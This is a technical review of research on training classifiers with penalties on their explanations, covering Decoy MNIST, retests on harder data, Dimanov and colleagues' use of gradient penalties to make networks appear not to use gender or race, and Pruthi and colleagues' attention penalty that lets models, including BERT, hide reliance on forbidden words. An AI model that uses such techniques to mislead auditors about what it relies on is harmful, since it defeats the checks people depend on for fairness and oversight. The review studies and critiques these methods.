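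The Iris-Cancer data join the records of 100 tumours to measurements of 100 iris flowers, matched so that the flower's species reveals the diagnosis. Four of the 34 numbers in each row describe the flower. The unpenalized network averaged 92 per cent accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but only 81 per cent when the test rows lacked the flower measurements. When those four columns were masked during training, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test rows included them.

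The third dataset consists of images of five by five pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the other class, neither is true. A network could learn either rule, and it learned the corner rule every time. Penalizing reliance on the corners made it switch to the other rule. Across a wide range of intermediate settings, it used both. The switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5 per cent of the data. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 were enough.

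The colour result is weaker evidence than the other two. Ross and colleagues measured the switch by counting where the largest input gradients lay, which is close to what they had penalized. Since each pixel takes one of only four colours, a network could in principle have zero gradient at those colours and still respond when a pixel changes from one to another, like the cubic term in the loan example. Testing the network on images that satisfy one rule and violate the other would have shown which rule it used.

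### Accuracy with the shortcut broken

The penalized network scored 96 per cent on the test images, so any remaining reliance on the grey square must have been too weak to change many answers. Clean gradients on the training images would not have been enough to show this, because the network could have kept using the square and merely flattened its response around the ten shades found there. On the test images, however, the square would still have pushed such a network towards the wrong digit most of the time, and a network that followed the square completely would have scored about 10 per cent.

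Inspecting the penalized explanation could not have shown this, because the gradient is clean whether the network has stopped using the square or still uses it in a hidden way. Accuracy on the altered images can separate the two cases because it depends on the network's outputs, and it was never part of the loss. Removing pixels can produce images unlike the training data, but this test avoids that problem because a digit with the wrong shade of grey in its corner still looks like a training image.

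This test works only if someone knows about the shortcut, however, and can separate it from the label. A network that passes when the grey squares are random may still rely on another shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

### A second accurate rule

On Decoy MNIST, the same network can reach 98 per cent training accuracy from the digits alone. Ignoring the square therefore lowers its accuracy by less than 2 points, and a moderate penalty can outweigh that loss. In the 2019 attacks on saliency maps, by contrast, the network often needed the penalized pixels.

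In the colour data, the other rule is harder to learn because three pixels can have different colours in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, whereas the corners can match in only 4. Penalizing the corners therefore lowered accuracy when training examples were scarce, and the network needed a larger training set to make up for it. Penalizing everything except the corners let the network reach 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty.

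Ross and colleagues also tried a version without an expert, which they call find-another-explanation. They train a network, mask the inputs where its gradients are largest, and train again with that mask, adding to it each round. This produces a series of networks that classify about equally well for different reasons, and a person picks the best one. On Decoy MNIST, one extra round recovered the baseline accuracy, although nobody had identified the square as a problem. On Iris-Cancer, later rounds relied less on the flowers and did better on the test rows without them.

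By the last round on Decoy MNIST, however, some of the networks' gradients pointed to the grey squares again. A likely reason is that the masks had grown to cover much of the digits, so relying on the squares no longer drew a larger penalty than relying on the digits. If so, the penalty removed the shortcut only while another accurate rule remained unpenalized.

### Retests on harder data

Four later studies applied the same gradient penalty to harder problems and compared it with other methods.

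In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) replaced the gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits each logit into the part that comes from a chosen group of inputs and the rest. They penalized the first part. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used chest X-rays in which the hospital or camera angle predicted the disease, and reversed that relation in the test set.

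Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, did not use the explanation but altered the masked inputs during training and required the network to keep giving the correct answer. Their best versions combined this with the gradient penalty. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, extended the gradient penalty from each training point to the neighbourhood around it.

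Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst, such as harmless skin lesions without the telltale patch. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means the shortcut is systematically misleading the model.

| Study | Data | Measure | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Best other method |
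|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues | Decoy MNIST | accuracy | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| | Coloured digits | accuracy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31.0 |
| | Skin lesions without patches | AUC | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Viviano and colleagues | Enlarged hearts | AUC | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| | Pneumonia | AUC | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Heo, Piratla and colleagues | Harder decoy digits | worst group | 10.5 | 46.2 | 95.8 |
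| | Plant leaves | worst group | 54.8 | 68.2 | 80.1 |
| | Skin lesions | worst group | 55.9 | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Decoy MNIST | worst group | 22.4 | 85.4 | 94.7 |
| | Decoy skin images | worst group | 48.4 | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| | Decoy film reviews | worst group | 0.1 | 64.7 | 83.0 |
| | Skin lesions | worst group | 51.7 | 63.0 | 78.2 |
| | Plant leaves | worst group | 52.5 | 64.8 | 82.3 |

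The gradient penalty helped in nine of the thirteen comparisons, made no difference in two and did harm in two. Another method usually helped more. In some of these tests, including the X-rays and the harder decoy digits, the shortcut was also broken in the tuning data. Developers often have no such data, so the failures are more informative than the successes.

The coloured digits are the clearest failure. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the test images inverted the colours. The shortcut lies on the same pixels as the digit, so no mask can separate the two. Rieger and colleagues penalized the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and reached 31.0 per cent accuracy. With the gradient penalty, colour still decided nearly every answer. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether the gradients shrank while the network still used colour, which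 would be concealed reliance, or whether the penalty never shrank them.

The skin lesion results are harder to interpret. About half the harmless lesions in this collection have a coloured patch in the picture, and none of the cancers do. Rieger and colleagues found that the gradient penalty did worse than no penalty, but memory limits had forced them to train with small batches, a low learning rate and little tuning. Heo, Piratla and colleagues found an improvement in the worst group, but their figures for each group make it look less impressive. Accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9 to 67.1 per cent, while accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6 to 63.2, so the average of the two fell from about 67.8 to 65.2.

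A network would show roughly this trade-off if it no longer treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer, or if it had simply become more likely to classify any lesion as harmless. The results for harmless lesions with a patch give some support to the second explanation. Accuracy on them rose from 96.5 to 99.0 per cent, although losing the patch as a clue should, if anything, make them harder to classify.

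Ghitu and colleagues found a related problem in their own run on the skin lesions, where the penalized network had become insensitive to both the marked and the unmarked regions. Its worst-group accuracy rose by 11 points, but its average accuracy over the groups fell from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent.

According to *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), penalizing wrong reasons does not necessarily teach a model the right ones, and developers who know about a spurious correlation would do better to remove it from the data. Rieger and colleagues compared the two approaches on the skin lesions, and the results were about equal. Leaving out the training images with patches gave an AUC of 0.88 on patch-free test images, and their penalty gave 0.89. But deleting images is not an option when every example contains the shortcut.

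Removing a column can also leave its information in other columns, as with the postcode in the loan example. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict reoffending from American court data, and these wrongly classed 47 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44 and 23 per cent. When Rieger and colleagues used their explanation term to increase the importance of race, the rates fell to 39 and 20 per cent with no loss of accuracy, because the network could then learn how the other columns depend on race. A developer who assumed that a low attribution to race means a fair model would have made the mistake of using the term to reduce the importance of race.

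### Flat at the training points, sloped in between

The gradient penalty acts only at the training points, so a network can keep the penalty low and still depend on the shortcut elsewhere. Heo, Piratla and colleagues show this with a small network and points with two coordinates, the second of which is the shortcut. The penalized network's decision boundary was vertical near each training point, so the network's gradient with respect to the second coordinate was close to zero there. Between the points the boundary curved, and the network's decisions still depended on that coordinate.

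Here the model's reliance is concealed even though there is no attacker. The toy problem is smaller than a real application, but it shows that a penalty added in good faith can lead gradient descent to the kind of solution that the cubic term illustrated.

Raising the weight penalty λ₂ straightened the boundary. Heo, Piratla and colleagues give a theoretical reason, using a statistical model in which a length scale ℓ sets how quickly a function can change. Even when they force the slope along the shortcut to be exactly zero at every training point, moving the shortcut by δ changes the function by at least an amount proportional to δ · E[1/ℓ²]. In this set-up, only a large ℓ, meaning a very smooth function, can keep that change small. But smoothing also makes the function less sensitive to relevant features, which may explain the insensitive networks on the skin lesions.

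Altering the masked inputs during training avoids the problem in low dimensions, because the network must also give the right answer between the training points. It works less well when the shortcut has many parts. Suppose D irrelevant inputs each equal the label exactly, while one relevant input equals it with noise of variance 1/K. If the developer adds noise of unit variance to the irrelevant inputs, the best linear model gives the relevant input a weight of only K/(K + D). With K = 10 and D = 90, that is 0.1. On the harder decoy digits, where half of every image is a shortcut, the gradient penalty alone reached 46.2 per cent accuracy in the worst group, the best perturbation method alone reached 51.4, and the two together reached 95.8.

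The method of Ghitu and colleagues penalizes the largest change in the gradient that it can find within a distance ε of each training point, changing only the masked inputs. If the gradient stays below some value g throughout that neighbourhood, a move of length ε can change the output by at most g · ε, so a clean explanation guarantees a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change. Finding the true maximum is intractable for large networks. Their most reliable version calculates an upper limit instead, and it was the best or close to the best on the four image datasets where they used it. The computation it requires limits it to smaller networks, but versions that search for the maximum need less computation and also beat the original penalty in most tests.

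Simply replacing the gradient with SmoothGrad, which was harder to fool in the 2019 attacks, helped less. Worst-group accuracy stayed at about 85 per cent on Decoy MNIST. On film reviews it rose from 64.7 to 68.6 per cent, but this difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

### Better maps and better predictions

If a penalty works by improving the explanation, the networks with the cleanest maps should perform best when the shortcut stops working. Viviano and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the most highlighted region of each map overlapped with the region an expert would use.

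Better maps and better predictions went together on synthetic images, where the network had to count crosses and a box in one corner revealed the answer. They did not on the X-rays. For pneumonia, penalizing the gradient of the difference between the two logits gave the best maps, with an overlap of 0.17 against 0.10 for the ordinary network, but raised the AUC only from 0.20 to 0.49, which is still no better than guessing. Making the network's internal activations similar for an image with and without its background gave the highest AUC, 0.68, but an overlap of only 0.08.

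Viviano and colleagues suggest that the confounder may not be confined to one part of the image. A camera angle changes the whole picture, including the lungs, so a network can ignore everything outside the lungs and still detect the angle. The improved map then correctly shows which region the network uses, but it is misleading about what the network has learned there. The datasets were fairly small, with large artificial shifts between training and test, and Viviano and colleagues warn against concluding that maps and generalization are never related.

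The size of the penalized gradient was an equally poor guide in Heo, Piratla and colleagues' experiment on the harder decoy digits. The typical gradient over the decoy half of the image was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7, almost 3,000 times as large, with one of the perturbation methods. Yet the two networks had nearly the same worst-group accuracy, at 46.2 and 47.6 per cent respectively. The gradient penalty had also shrunk the gradients over the digit, so those over the decoy were still about a quarter as large.

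### Moving the penalty inside the network

The favourable evidence became stronger when Fel and colleagues penalized reliance on a concept inside the network. They trained on 2,066 pictures of birds, with every landbird on a land background and every waterbird on water, so a network could predict the label from either the bird or the background. The test set showed each bird on both backgrounds. An ordinary network scored 51.6 per cent in the worst group, while networks with various attribution penalties at the last layer scored between 93 and 97.7 per cent. The penalties required extra information about which direction in the network's activations represented the background. To estimate it, the researchers showed the network 64 birds on both backgrounds, without class labels, and took the average difference in activations.

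Penalizing only the original direction improved accuracy, but the network began to encode the background along other directions. Recalculating the direction every 50 steps tracked these changes and raised worst-group accuracy from about 85 to 95 per cent. The developer therefore has to keep updating the penalized direction throughout training, and do so faster than the network's encoding of the feature changes.

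The penalty's effect also depended on which attribution was penalized. With a penalty on the plain gradient, the classifier largely stopped using the background, but a probe could still read it from the activations. Penalizing the gradient multiplied by the activation meant that training could also lower the penalty by shrinking the activations, and the network largely stopped encoding the background.

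Fel and colleagues compared these penalties, applied at a middle layer, with LEACE applied at the same layer. LEACE erases a concept by making the average activations the same for every value of that concept. After LEACE, linear probes at that layer could barely detect the background, but a nonlinear probe detected it almost perfectly, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers. After training with the attribution penalties, the original probe could still easily detect the background, and those networks did better on the birds with mismatched backgrounds.

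## The same kind of penalty used to conceal: Dimanov and colleagues (2020)

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) used a penalty much like the 2017 one for the opposite purpose, to make classifiers appear not to depend on features such as gender, race or age. They took networks already trained on records of real people and trained them further with an added term that shrinks the gradient for one sensitive feature. After 100 steps, six popular attribution methods ranked that feature near the bottom, and accuracy had usually fallen by only a few points.

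Dimanov and colleagues call the procedure an attack, and later literature treats it as one. Baniecki and Biecek list it alongside the saliency-map attacks of 2019, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) counts deliberate manipulation among the most significant findings in its field. But an honest bank developer could run the same code to retrain a finished model and lower its attribution to race.

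### Two penalties on an input gradient

The loss is:

L′ = L + (α/n) · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

L is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and n is the number of training records. xᵢⱼ is the value of the sensitive feature j in record i, and α sets the weight of the penalty. The added term measures how fast the loss changes with small changes to the sensitive feature in each record. It sums absolute values (an L1 norm), whereas the 2017 penalty sums squares.

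| | Ross and colleagues (2017) | Dimanov and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | stop the network from using a feature | make the network appear not to use it |
| Penalized gradient | sum of the log probabilities | cross-entropy loss |
| Norm | squares | absolute values |
| Starting point | new network | trained network |
| Penalized inputs | a mask that can differ between examples | one column for everyone |
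| Data | a planted shortcut that fails in the test set | a real feature that stays informative in the test set |

The choice of norm matters least, because Dimanov and colleagues also tried penalising the squared gradients and penalising only the largest gradient, and all three versions gave very similar networks once they had adjusted α. Ross and colleagues had suggested an L1 version as future work in their 2017 paper, and fairness as a possible application. Dimanov and colleagues do not cite that paper, but compare their term with an L1 gradient penalty that Kiritoshi and colleagues had used in 2019 to remove noise from attribution maps. Researchers had by then used similar penalties for three different purposes.

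The difference in data matters more. On Decoy MNIST, a network that hid its reliance on the grey square would have done badly on the test set. In the records Dimanov and colleagues used, gender or age predicts the outcome as well in the test set as in the training set, so a network that keeps using it keeps its accuracy. High test accuracy therefore could not show whether a network had stopped using gender or age or had only hidden that use.

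The penalized gradients also differ when a network is confident. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) prove in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of the logits multiplied by the network's error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If the network classifies a record correctly with 99.9 per cent confidence, the error is 0.001, so the penalty of Dimanov and colleagues is almost zero, however strongly the logits depend on gender. The 2017 penalty is close to full strength on the same record.

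### Gender drops out of the top five

Dimanov and colleagues tested ten sensitive features across four datasets. Adult contains American census data for predicting income, German contains credit records, Bank contains a bank's marketing data, and COMPAS contains the court data on reoffending. The networks had zero to nine hidden layers of 100 units each, with ten random starts for each depth.

Dimanov and colleagues first trained each network normally, with a penalty on the size of its weights. They chose this kind of penalty because it keeps many weights active, which leaves more directions in which the later manipulation can change the network. Then they trained for 100 steps on the new loss with α = 3, using Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

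Two of the six attribution methods use only the slope at the record. One uses it alone, and the other multiplies it by the input. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline record to the actual one. The version of SHAP that Dimanov and colleagues used averages these sums over many baselines. The sixth method is LIME.

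The results below are for gender on the Adult training records, in networks with five hidden layers. A rank of 0 means gender was the most important feature, and a rank of 13 means it was the least important.

| Method | Mean rank before | Mean rank after | Records with gender in the top five, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,984.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485.0 | 3.2 |
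| Integrated gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,510.5 | 5.3 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821.1 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029.1 | 28.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904.2 | 0.0 |

The counts are not whole numbers because they are averages over ten random starts. The effect carried over to new records, with an average penalized slope of 0.110 on the Adult training records and 0.111 on the test records. Dimanov and colleagues found this noteworthy because the network might have bent its decision boundary only near the training points. The result is less surprising for gender, since every test record has one of the same two values as the training records.

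For gender in the Adult dataset, test accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points across all ten depths. For the other features in Adult, Bank and COMPAS, the average drop was between 2.2 and 3.2 points. For the two features in the German dataset, it was 4.2 and 5.8 points, but the results varied so much between depths that these averages are not very informative.

Accuracy understates how many individual predictions changed. On Adult gender, the retrained and original networks disagreed on 10.3 per cent of test records. Given the fall in accuracy, this implies that about 6.5 per cent of records went from correct to wrong predictions and 3.8 per cent from wrong to correct. On COMPAS, the networks disagreed on more than 18 per cent of defendants. Baniecki and Biecek note that attacks on the explanations of single predictions can change a model's overall behaviour, which could make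 the attacks easier to detect. Here, an auditor with a copy of the original network could find many changed predictions.

The attack also needed tuning. Values of α between 0.1 and 10 worked well. Much larger values produced a constant network, which ignored every feature, and plain gradient descent was much more likely than Adam to produce one. A constant network's zero attribution to gender is accurate, but the network is useless to both an attacker and a good-faith developer, so either would discard it and change the settings.

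### Evidence that the networks still used the feature

Dimanov and colleagues argue that their retrained networks still used the sensitive feature and that the retraining only concealed this. Their main evidence is a comparison with networks that could not use the feature, because it had the same value in every record during training. They kept the constant column so that all the networks had the same number of weights. With five hidden layers, the retrained networks were nearly as accurate as the originals and clearly more accurate than the networks trained with the constant feature. A network that had learned to ignore gender should have had no such advantage. The advantage also grew with depth, which they take as a sign that more complex networks extract more from a feature they appear not to use.

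They also drew partial dependence plots, which show how a network's average output changes with the value of the sensitive feature. They report that the model "can change significantly with respect to the target attribute", although its decision boundary had moved little overall. This could mean that the output still varies with the feature, or that the retrained network responds to the feature differently from the original. Only the first would be evidence of concealed reliance. The second would also be true if the curve had become flat, which would suggest that the network no longer relied on the feature.

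The comparison with the constant feature has a weakness too, at least on Adult. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, ran a close variant of the experiment, again starting from a trained network and with α = 3. Because sex has only two values in the data, they replaced the gradient with a finite difference:

|f(record with sex = 1) − f(record with sex = 0)|

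This is how much the network's output changes when someone switches only the sex entry in a record. After 200 more batches, the output no longer depended on that entry. Test accuracy was unchanged, and the two networks agreed on more than 98.5 per cent of the records.

A network can therefore ignore the sex entry on Adult without losing accuracy, presumably because marital status and relationship (such as husband or wife) carry most of the same information. If so, the networks that Dimanov and colleagues trained with a constant gender column should have done about as well as the originals. Something other than the missing information may have made them perform worse, in which case outperforming them is little evidence about whether a network uses gender. The comparison is not exact, since Begley and colleagues used a smaller network with a single hidden layer and prepared the data differently.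 The argument of Dimanov and colleagues may be stronger for features that are harder to reconstruct from the others.

Their attribution results also contain a clue. Suppose a network's output is flat near gender = 0 and near gender = 1 but jumps in between. The plain gradient would miss the jump. Integrated gradients would usually detect it if the baseline record had the other gender, because the line between the two records crosses the jump. The version of SHAP they used averages over many baselines, so it should detect the jump too, and LIME would have a fair chance because it alters the inputs. Yet integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all ranked gender far lower after retraining. Either the networks really relied on gender less than before, or retraining hid their reliance in a subtler way than by flattening the slope at the two recorded values.

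The simplest check would be to switch the gender entry in each test record and count how many predictions change. The experiments show convincingly that the penalty lowers attributions under all six methods, but without that count it is much less clear how much the networks' use of the feature fell as well.

### An unfair network that ignores age

Dimanov and colleagues introduce their argument with an example that illustrates a different point. Five people, one young and four mature, apply for a good outcome such as a loan. The network ignores age and bases its decisions on one other input. It correctly approves two of the mature applicants and rejects the other two, but it wrongly rejects the young applicant. Among deserving applicants, it therefore approves every mature person and no young one. Adding more deserving mature applicants to the data would push the mature group's overall approval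 rate towards 100 per cent, while the young group's stayed at zero.

The network in this example does not use age, so the zero attribution to age is correct and conceals nothing. The example supports the claim that attributions are a poor test of fairness, but it is not evidence that a penalty makes attributions misleading.

The fairness measurements have the same limitation. Dimanov and colleagues calculated six standard measures before and after retraining, such as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Unfairness rose, fell or stayed about the same, depending on the dataset and feature. The appendix to an earlier workshop version of *You Shouldn't Trust Me* states that shallower networks consistently became more unfair, but the caption of the accompanying chart describes no consistent pattern. Neither a rise nor a fall would show whether a network still used gender,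 since a network can discriminate through other columns or use gender in a way that happens to narrow the gap.

The network that Begley and colleagues retrained illustrates the first of these possibilities. It predicted a high income for men more often than for women, and the gap between the two rates fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, even though the network no longer used the sex entry. Begley and colleagues had designed a different kind of attribution, which divides this gap among the inputs. The share of sex fell to zero, and the shares of marital status and relationship rose. Because the shares always add up to the gap, someone can still lower one input's share but cannot lower the total without narrowing the gap. In the loan example, the bank would see the unfairness attributed to the postcode instead.

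### A one-feature model with two outcomes

A model with a single adjustable weight shows how the same penalty can remove reliance or hide it. The model is an illustration and does not come from any of these papers. Let x be a sensitive feature with the value 0 or 1, and let the model's output be the probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 0.5)))

The curve is S-shaped, and the weight k sets its steepness in the middle. The model's real use of the feature is f(1) − f(0), the change in output when x goes from 0 to 1. The gradient attribution is the slope of the curve at x = 0 or x = 1, and the slope is the same at both points.

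At k = 2, the slope at the data points is 0.393 and the output changes by 0.462. At k = 20, the slope is 0.0009, but the output changes by 0.9999. The second model depends on the feature almost completely, yet its gradient attribution is more than 400 times smaller. Its curve is flat at 0 and 1 and rises steeply halfway between them, where there are no data.

If gradient descent lowers only the slope at the data points, then for a given penalty the starting value of k alone determines whether the model stops using the feature or keeps using it while the attribution hides this, whatever the developer intended. The slope is zero at k = 0, rises to a maximum of about 0.448 at k = 3.09, and falls towards zero for larger k. If training starts at k = 3, each step lowers k, and the model gradually stops using the feature. If it starts at k = 3.2, each step raises k, and the model uses the feature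 more while the feature's attribution shrinks.

Some penalties can remove this dependence on the starting point. Suppose the correct label always equals x. The table compares the slope with the quantities used in the other penalties.

| Penalized quantity | Formula | k = 2 | k = 20 | Effect of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the output | k·f(1)·(1 − f(1)) | 0.393 | 0.0009 | lowers k below 3.09, raises it above |
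| Slope of the loss, as in Dimanov and colleagues | k / (1 + exp(k/2)) | 0.538 | 0.0009 | lowers k below 2.56, raises it above |
| Slope of the summed log probabilities, as in Ross and colleagues | k·tanh(k/4) | 0.924 | 20.0 | always lowers k |
| Change in output when x switches, as in Begley and colleagues | tanh(k/4) | 0.462 | 0.9999 | always lowers k |

The loss slope can fall in two ways because the error multiplies the gradient, and a confident, correct model makes almost no error. A model can therefore reduce this penalty by becoming more certain of answers it bases on the sensitive feature. The 2017 penalty can't be reduced this way because it grows with k. In this model, the technical difference between the two papers would matter even if both groups had started from the same network with the same purpose.

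Real training also includes the cross-entropy, which here falls as k grows. With the loss of Dimanov and colleagues and α = 3, the turning point moves down to about k = 2.2, where the model gives the correct answer a probability of about 75 per cent. The total loss is 0.69 at k = 0, rises to 1.94 at the turning point and then falls towards zero as k grows. Concealing reliance on the feature therefore gives a lower loss than not relying on it, and a model that starts near k = 0 stays there only because gradient descent does not pass through the higher losses in between. If α is below 0.5, the loss has no such peak because the cross-entropy outweighs the penalty everywhere, and even a model that starts at k = 0 ends up relying on the feature with an attribution close to zero.

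This honest solution is a constant model that gives everyone a probability of 0.5, since x is the only input. With another informative feature, an honest model would lose less accuracy, as happened with the digits on Decoy MNIST. Begley and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from honesty on Adult.

### Where a developer starts

A new network usually starts with small weights, which corresponds to k near zero, but a trained network has already learned whichever features helped it. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) shows that the outputs of Inception, an ordinary image classifier, were flat around many real images, so the gradients there were a poor guide to which features mattered. This flatness appears only when the network has learned the features well and the image lies far from the decision boundary. Training on the classification loss alone, with no penalty on the gradients, had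 moved the network into the region where k is large.

Dimanov and colleagues started from trained networks because they wanted to disguise an existing model. A good-faith developer would often start there too, since people tend to discover that a model relies on race only after training it, and further training takes less computation than starting again. In this respect, the honest bank is more like the 2020 attackers than the 2017 researchers. Retraining from scratch with the penalty in place would lead the bank to the kind of model the 2017 researchers got, if the penalty were heavy enough.

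It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. A network with many weights can lower any of the gradient penalties, including the 2017 one, by flattening its logits at the recorded values, as the term 3r² − 2r³ does. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) had already noted that gradient penalties guarantee only local flatness. For a feature coded 0 or 1, the step that matters is the full one between 0 and 1. The penalty of Begley and colleagues measures that step directly, so a network cannot satisfy it on a given record while still responding to the switch, though it can rely on other columns instead.

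Varga and colleagues, however, report that gradient descent did not find solutions of this kind in their experiments on real and synthetic tasks, and that the penalized networks classified new images better. But they penalized sensitivity to the whole input, so the network had no particular feature to hide. The small network that Heo, Piratla and colleagues trained in 2023 did find such a solution when the penalty covered only the shortcut.

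Dimanov and colleagues did not apply their loss to new networks, and Ross and colleagues reported no results for their penalty on networks that had already learned the shortcut. An experiment could apply each penalty to both kinds of network, using the same data, and then switch the sensitive entry to measure how much each network really relies on it. This would show how much of the difference between the papers comes from the kind of network each started with.

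## Penalizing attention to forbidden words: Pruthi and colleagues (2020)

Dimanov and colleagues left it unclear how much their retrained networks still used the sensitive feature. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on text, and it leaves less doubt. They penalized classifiers for attending to certain words, and chose tasks that a model cannot do as well without those words. A penalized model that keeps its full accuracy is therefore very probably still using the words.

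### Attention weights and the penalty

A text classifier with attention turns each word into a vector hᵢ and gives it a weight αᵢ. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The classifier then labels the text using only the weighted sum c = Σ αᵢhᵢ.

A word with a weight of zero adds nothing to this sum, so many developers take the weights to show which words mattered and display them as highlighting over the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in 2019 to check whether models that predict people's occupations from biographies rely on words such as "she".

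This reading of the weights was already in dispute, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as contested. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for alternative weights after training and often found very different ones that hardly changed the output. Pruthi and colleagues objected that no model actually produces those weights, so nobody would rely on them as an explanation. They changed the weights that the model itself produces, by adding a term to the training loss:

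R = −λ · log(1 − Σ αᵢmᵢ)

Here mᵢ is 1 if word i is on a list of forbidden words and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total attention on forbidden words, so the logarithm applies to the attention left for permitted words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.30 when forbidden words receive 90 per cent of the attention, 0.69 when they receive half, and 0.01 when they receive 1 per cent.

Attention weights are fully differentiable, so training can optimize them directly. This adds little computation because the network already computes the weights to produce its answer, whereas a penalty on an input gradient requires differentiating a gradient.

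### The same term in good faith

A developer who wanted a hiring model to ignore gender could use this same penalty. In *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a nearly identical penalty for an honest purpose. Their classifiers were meant to detect aggression in tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, so that outreach workers could step in early. An existing model often classified a tweet as aggressive because of words such as "a" or "on".

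Experts marked the words that made each tweet aggressive, and the penalty pushed the network to spread its attention evenly over those words. If the experts marked only one word and every other word counts as forbidden, this penalty has the same formula as Pruthi and colleagues' penalty, the negative logarithm of the attention on the marked word.

Zhong and colleagues then tested the model without looking at its attention. They inserted each of six harmless function words into 800 tweets and counted how many predictions flipped to aggression. On average, 21.9 flipped for a network without the penalty and 13.3 for one with it. The penalty therefore reduced the network's reliance on the wrong words by roughly two fifths. Macro F1, an overall score that balances missed cases against false alarms, rose slightly from 68.0 to 69.8. The remaining flips could come from attention that the penalty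 had not removed, or from information that had moved to other positions.

Developers of hate-speech classifiers have had similar aims. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) regularizes the explanations of words that name social groups. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) regularizes attention directly and needs no list of such words.

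### Four tasks that depend on the forbidden words

Pruthi and colleagues used four classification tasks:

- **Occupation:** decide from a short biography whether someone is a surgeon or another kind of physician. The forbidden words indicate gender.
- **Gender identification:** decide whether a Wikipedia biography is about a man or a woman. The pronouns in the text determine the label, and the forbidden words are these gender words.
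- **Sentiment:** decide whether a film review is positive. Each review comes with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review is forbidden.
- **Reference letters:** predict whether a graduate school admitted the applicant. The forbidden words are the percentile and rank at the end of the letter.

Pruthi and colleagues trained three kinds of model. In the embedding model, hᵢ is the word's own vector, so words do not interact before attention combines them. The BiLSTM reads the text in both directions, so each hᵢ also depends on the surrounding words. BERT is a much larger pretrained model with twelve layers, each containing twelve sets of attention weights called heads.

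The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the percentage of attention on forbidden words in brackets. For BERT, it shows the version that penalizes the average over heads.

| Task | Model | Forbidden words removed | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embedding | 93.8 | 96.3 (51.4) | 96.2 (4.6) | 96.2 (1.3) |
| | BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3) | 96.4 (0.08) | 96.7 (<0.01) |
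| | BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 (13.9) | 97.2 (0.01) | 97.2 (<0.001) |
| Gender | Embedding | 66.8 | 100 (99.2) | 99.4 (3.4) | 99.2 (0.8) |
| | BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 (96.8) | 100 (<0.001) | 100 (<0.001) |
| | BERT | 72.8 | 100 (80.8) | 99.9 (<0.001) | 99.9 (<0.001) |
| Sentiment | Embedding | 48.9 | 70.7 (48.4) | 67.9 (36.4) | 48.4 (8.7) |
| | BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7) | 60.6 (0.04) | 61.0 (0.07) |
| | BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 (59.0) | 90.9 (<0.01) | 90.6 (<0.001) |
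| Letters | Embedding | 74.2 | 77.5 (2.3) | 76.8 (0.5) | 76.9 (0.1) |
| | BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 (4.9) | 76.9 (3.9) | 74.2 (<0.01) |
| | BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 (2.6) | 76.2 (<0.1) | 75.2 (<0.01) |

The gender identification task gives the clearest evidence that a model can hide its reliance on forbidden words. A BiLSTM reached only 63.3 per cent accuracy without the pronouns, so the penalized BiLSTM, which reached 100 per cent, must have used them even though its attention to them was close to zero. In the occupation task, the penalty lowered the BiLSTM's attention to gender words from 50.3 to 0.08 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. That is only about 3 points higher than the model without gender words, a difference of roughly 150 of the 5,037 test biographies.

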